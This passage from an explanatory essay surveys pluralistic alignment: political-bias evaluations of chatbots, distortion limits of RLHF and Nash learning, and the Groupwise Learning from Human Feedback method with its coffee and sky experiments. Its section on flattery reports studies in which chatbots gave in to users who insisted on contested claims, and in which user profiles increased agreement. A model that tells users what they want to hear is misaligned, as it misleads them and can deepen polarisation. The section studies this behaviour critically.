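Anthropic tests the results by giving a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite perspectives, such as requests for a Democratic and a Republican argument about healthcare. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main test, checks whether the two answers are equally helpful and detailed. On 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

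These scores don't measure equal approval, because a model can help both sides equally well when they ask for arguments and still give a default answer that one side prefers. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released between the models in its two reports, had a gap of 0.06 in favour of liberals in Stray and colleagues' study. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat its test, although Stray and colleagues describe companies' tests as proprietary and opaque.

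OpenAI also aims for a model without political bias in any direction, and its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents an automated test for tracking progress. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the company found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. It has also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, according to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*. Stray and colleagues later asked people on both sides about the default answers of a newer model, GPT-5.4. Liberals' approval was 0.12 higher than conservatives', the largest gap among the five models.

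## Different answers for different groups

In the chatbot example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority yields an average of 0.92. No policy that treats everyone alike can raise the average above 0.82, whichever welfare function the developer picks.

Brodkey and colleagues present *Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback* (GLHF), a method for learning such tailored answers. It extends earlier work on how much utility a policy can lose when its training data contain only comparisons.

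### What comparisons cannot reveal

*Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people get, on average, half the utility they could have had. In the college admissions example, the answer that wins the pooled vote has an average utility of 0.44 and the other answer has 0.60, so the distortion is 0.60/0.44, or 1.36.

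Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how high distortion can get with unlimited data. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person prefers *y* to *y′* with probability σ(β × (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y′*))). This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each person separately. A higher *temperature* parameter β means that people more consistently choose the response they value more. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.

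Suppose β is 10 and about 32% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 68% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The 32% almost always vote for the special response, while the 68% vote against it only 73% of the time because their preference is weak. Every pair of responses then splits the vote evenly. The special response is worth 0.32 on average and the others 0.07, but the votes don't show which one is special. With many responses, any method will probably pick a wrong one.

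Making the majority larger and its preferences weaker gives the general limit. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 5 when β is 10. If people supply several comparisons each, a method could in principle exploit the links between one person's choices. The limit still applies to any method that seldom picks a response that loses every head-to-head vote, and RLHF is such a method.

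RLHF can do considerably worse than this limit. Without a KL penalty, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the limit, when β is large. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens when people mostly compare two responses with a third one that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model learns how each of the two does against the third, and may rank the two in the wrong order. The KL penalty then prevents the policy from switching to the third.

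Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss requires this kind of mismatch. Developers can avoid that loss by having people compare the starting model's own responses and by capping extreme rewards. RLHF's distortion then grows only in proportion to β, as it does with the best possible method.

The problem also affects public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, fits one Bradley-Terry score to each model. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

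### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a random person prefers one to the other. The training goal is a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time:

maximise over π the lowest value, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

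Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium. In training, the policy competes against a mixture of itself and the starting model, and its reward is its estimated chance of winning. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a more stable training procedure and applies it to language models.

Nash learning can produce a lottery over responses. Suppose 32% of people prefer Y to X, 34% prefer X to Z, 34% prefer Z to Y, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. Every response then loses to another. RLHF with a weak KL penalty would always give X, because its Borda count is slightly higher, while Nash learning gives X 34% of the time, Y 34% and Z 32%. Munos and colleagues argue that this mix better reflects the diversity of preferences.

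But the chatbot example contains no such cycle. A beats both B and C with 80% of the vote, so Nash learning always gives A, and the minority gets 0.1.

Nash learning does offer a guarantee about average utility. No rival beats its policy more than half the time, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues use straight lines above and below the logistic curve to turn this fact about votes into a bound on average utility. That bound equals the limit above, so no method that gives everyone the same lottery has a better worst case. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole population, not any group within it.

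### How GLHF combines overlapping groups

If the groups did not overlap, a developer could run Nash learning once for each. But a woman over 45 with children belongs to several groups and can receive only one lottery. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would turn ten groups into up to 1,024 learning problems, most with very little data.

GLHF instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. It works with a fixed list of responses to a single prompt, and each person in the training data makes one comparison:

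1. A person arrives, and the system looks up their groups. It mixes those groups' lotteries, giving more influence to groups with larger weights.
2. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and the person picks one.
3. The winner gets a positive score and the loser a negative one. An unexpected winner, which the mixture seldom gives, scores more.
4. Each of the person's groups shifts its lottery towards the winner. A group's weight rises if its own lottery would have scored better than the mixture.

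Suppose the mixture gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and the person prefers B to A. B scores 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and A scores −0.2/0.7 = −0.29, so the mixture's average score is zero. The lottery for one of the person's groups is 20% A, 50% B and 30% C, which averages 0.30. At the largest step sizes the method allows, this group's weight rises by 15% and its lottery becomes 10% A, 69% B and 20% C. This example ignores the KL limit, which keeps every lottery close to a starting one.

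After training, the system averages the policies from all the rounds. New users don't have to compare anything, because their group memberships determine the lottery they get.

### What GLHF guarantees

With enough data, no fixed lottery is noticeably preferred to GLHF's policy within any of the groups. Brodkey and colleagues measure this by the *margin*, which is a rival's chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing. With high probability, the margin within every group is at most

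8√*x* + 8*x*, where *x* = (*m* − 1) × *H* / *n*

Here *m* is the number of responses and *n* is the expected number of comparisons from the group. *H* depends on the KL limit and the required confidence, and grows slowly with the number of groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population therefore needs a dataset ten times as large as a group that makes up 10% does.

The formula gives only a weak guarantee for realistic amounts of data. In the coffee test described below, each training run included about 435 people aged 45 or over. At 95% confidence, the formula's upper bound on the margin for this group is about 2.5, which is uninformative because no margin can exceed 1. It would take nearly 200,000 comparisons from the group's members to guarantee that no fixed lottery wins more than 55% of comparisons within the group.

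As the data grow, each group's distortion falls to the limit from Gölz and colleagues or below it. The table shows what this means for different values of β:

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Chance when the gap is only 0.1 | Highest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 51% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 98% | 60% | 2.07 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 5.00 |
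| Infinite | 100% | 100% | No limit |

The guarantee is best when β is low, meaning that people choose almost at random. The share of votes then rises nearly in proportion to the gap in utility, so it shows how much people care. Perfectly consistent people vote the same way whether their preference is tiny or huge. But each noisier vote carries less information, so it takes more votes to reach the guarantee.

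Groups whose members agree do much better than the figures in the table. If everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, distortion approaches 1 whatever β is. If its groups were the true majority and minority, GLHF would learn to give A to one and B to the other.

However, the guarantee applies to a group's average, so when people are grouped by age, GLHF can fail to protect the minority within each group, as the maximin rule did. Every age group can have a distortion of 1 while its minority still gets 0.1.

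When groups overlap, the population's average can fall short even if no group's average does. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all want A, but the policy gives A only to the second kind. One group contains the first two kinds and another contains the last two. Each group gets half of what it could have had, but the whole population gets only a third, because both groups count the same well-served people. Including "everyone" as one of the groups extends the guarantee to the whole population.

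### Four coffees and a blue sky

The main experiment was the coffee test mentioned earlier. Brodkey and colleagues converted 3,369 people's ratings of the four coffees to utilities between 0 and 1. The higher-rated coffee always won the simulated comparisons. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who worked from home. The researchers trained on nine-tenths of the respondents and measured each group's distortion on the rest.

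The second experiment used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style.

| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| GLHF with "everyone" as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
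| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No learning, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee experiment, Nash learning, which ignores groups, left the worst-served group worse off than no learning would have. It moved towards coffees that most people liked but several groups did not. Letting the policies move further from equal shares made the worst-served group's result worse under Nash learning and better under GLHF.

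But GLHF does only slightly better than serving the coffees at random. For the population as a whole, its distortion was 0.992, compared with 1.005 for Nash learning, so its average utility was only about 1% higher. (A tailored policy can score below 1 because the benchmark is the best single lottery.)

The theory doesn't explain these results either, because perfectly consistent choices correspond to an infinite β, where the theory guarantees nothing. When the researchers simulated noisier choices with a β of 4, GLHF still had a lower worst-group distortion than Nash learning (1.09 versus 1.27). At a β of 0.5, a version of GLHF that compared random pairs of coffees had a worst-group distortion of 1.125, slightly worse than no learning. The theoretical limit at that β is 1.02, but it applies only with unlimited data.

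The experiments are small and favour GLHF in some ways. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average and did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group labels. The sky experiment involved no human judgements. Neither experiment trained a language model, and a real chatbot would have to generalise across prompts and write its own answers.

### Each group's own best as the standard

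GLHF compares a group's result with the best result any single lottery could give that group. MaxMin-RLHF compares groups' rewards with one another. Distortion is the inverse of the share of its best possible utility that a group receives. Like that share, which was discussed earlier, distortion needs no common unit across groups but depends on the zero point. In the coffee results, the lowest rating counts as zero.

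The standard also prevents a hard-to-please group from determining what everyone else gets. Under the maximin rule, a tiny third group that got at most 0.05 from any response could cause the chatbot to give A to everybody. GLHF can instead give A to that group and B to the minority.

It is also stricter than Group Robust Preference Optimization, which reduces the largest prediction loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues note that a group whose loss is below the largest may still be far from its own optimum.

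The weakness of distortion is that a group can get the best result available to it and still be badly off. The third group has a distortion of 1 even though every response is nearly worthless to it. Someone who looked only at distortion would conclude that the chatbot serves this group perfectly, when the group needs better responses than the ones available. Developers should therefore also report each group's utility, despite the problems of comparing utilities.

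### Knowing who belongs to which group

GLHF needs people's group memberships during training and for every answer. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that chatbots with user accounts can get this information from settings, custom instructions and stored memories. For the coffee groups, the chatbot would have to record users' gender, age, children and working arrangements. People may not want a chatbot to store these facts, and the harm from a leak could easily outweigh the benefit of a slightly better answer.

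If the system infers people's groups instead, its mistakes can cancel the benefit. Suppose the chatbot identifies each person's group correctly with probability *q*, and gives A to people it classifies as majority members and B to everyone else. Average utility is then 0.5 + 0.42 × *q*. If accuracy is below 76%, always giving A produces a higher average. Below 70%, the minority would be better off with C, because minority members mistaken for majority members get only 0.1.

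Correct labels can also lead to stereotyping. A woman who shares the majority's taste in coffee may instead get the coffee that other women prefer. Demographic traits explain little of the variation in most judgements, so this would happen often.

Letting users choose a group, such as "brief answers" or "technical detail", avoids most of these problems, and GLHF doesn't require groups to be demographic. People can also decline to say which group they belong to. In the coffee test, respondents who left a question blank were not in the groups that depended on it, but still belonged to "everyone". The drawback for people who decline is that the lottery for everyone tends to follow majority taste.

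User-level reward models avoid group labels by learning from each person's own choices. However, they need several choices from every user, and a record of those choices is also personal information.

### Flattery and separate audiences

A group may prefer an answer that flatters it to one that is accurate. Suppose the members of a group share a false belief, and value an accurate answer at 0.5 and an answer that confirms the belief at 0.8. For this group, a policy that always confirms the belief has a distortion of 1, and one that always gives the accurate answer has a distortion of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. With a shared policy, people outside the group would vote against the false answer, but tailoring the policy to each group removes their votes.

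In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a model that mirrors each user looks pluralistic only in aggregate, because its answers cover the full range of opinion but each person hears only their own view. They tested how two chatbots responded when a user made a claim involving contested values and then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of 100. Human coders judged that only 18.4% of Claude's revisions and 11.2% of GPT-4o's were based on new reasons.

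These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers wrote the prompts to pressure the chatbots, and in a third of them the user's claim was broadly correct. They also told the coders to record a revision as capitulation when its basis was unclear. More importantly, the chatbots had no profile of the user, so the test shows a general tendency to give in rather than an effect of tailoring.

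*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase came from the profile matching the user. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored profiles to more agreement, though not in every model. Llama 4 Scout was one exception, possibly because it is poor at building profiles. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, checks among other things whether a model always takes the user's side in moral and social dilemmas.

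In these tests the model reads about the user in its prompt, whereas GLHF trains on a group's choices. Training on those choices could make the problem worse, since it would directly reward whatever flattery the group prefers. A developer can remove false answers from the list before training, but this doesn't help with questions of value, where an answer can be one-sided without being false.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* warns that presenting politics only through a user's existing worldview could reinforce polarisation. It recommends that models recognise the user's views and also introduce others where appropriate. The ratings from Stray and colleagues' study of political answers suggest that this would lower users' approval only slightly. Replacing the balanced answers with tailored ones would raise each side's approval by only 0.06, and the two sides would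 no longer read the same arguments. How much tailoring would divide public knowledge over several years is unknown, because these studies measured single answers or conversations.

The case for tailoring is much stronger for style and level of detail. If one person reads a simple explanation of why the sky is blue and another reads a technical one, both learn the same facts.

### When one decision binds everyone

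GLHF assumes that a person's utility depends only on the response they receive. This is roughly true of an explanation or a recipe, but not of a decision that applies to everyone. Suppose city councillors ask a chatbot which speed limit to adopt, and A, B and C are the options. The chatbot could recommend A to councillors from the majority and B to those from the minority, but the council can adopt only one, so the 0.92 average is no longer possible.

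The same problem arises when the chatbot's answer to one user affects another person. A landlord and a tenant may each ask whether the landlord can keep a deposit. If the chatbot tells each of them what people in their position like to hear, both will be satisfied with their answers, but the answers won't help them settle the dispute.

In such cases a developer has to return to a common policy and choose between the average, a floor, the maximin rule or something in between. Tailored advice beforehand could even make agreement harder. The council's best compromise may be C, but the chatbot would never have recommended C because it is neither group's favourite.
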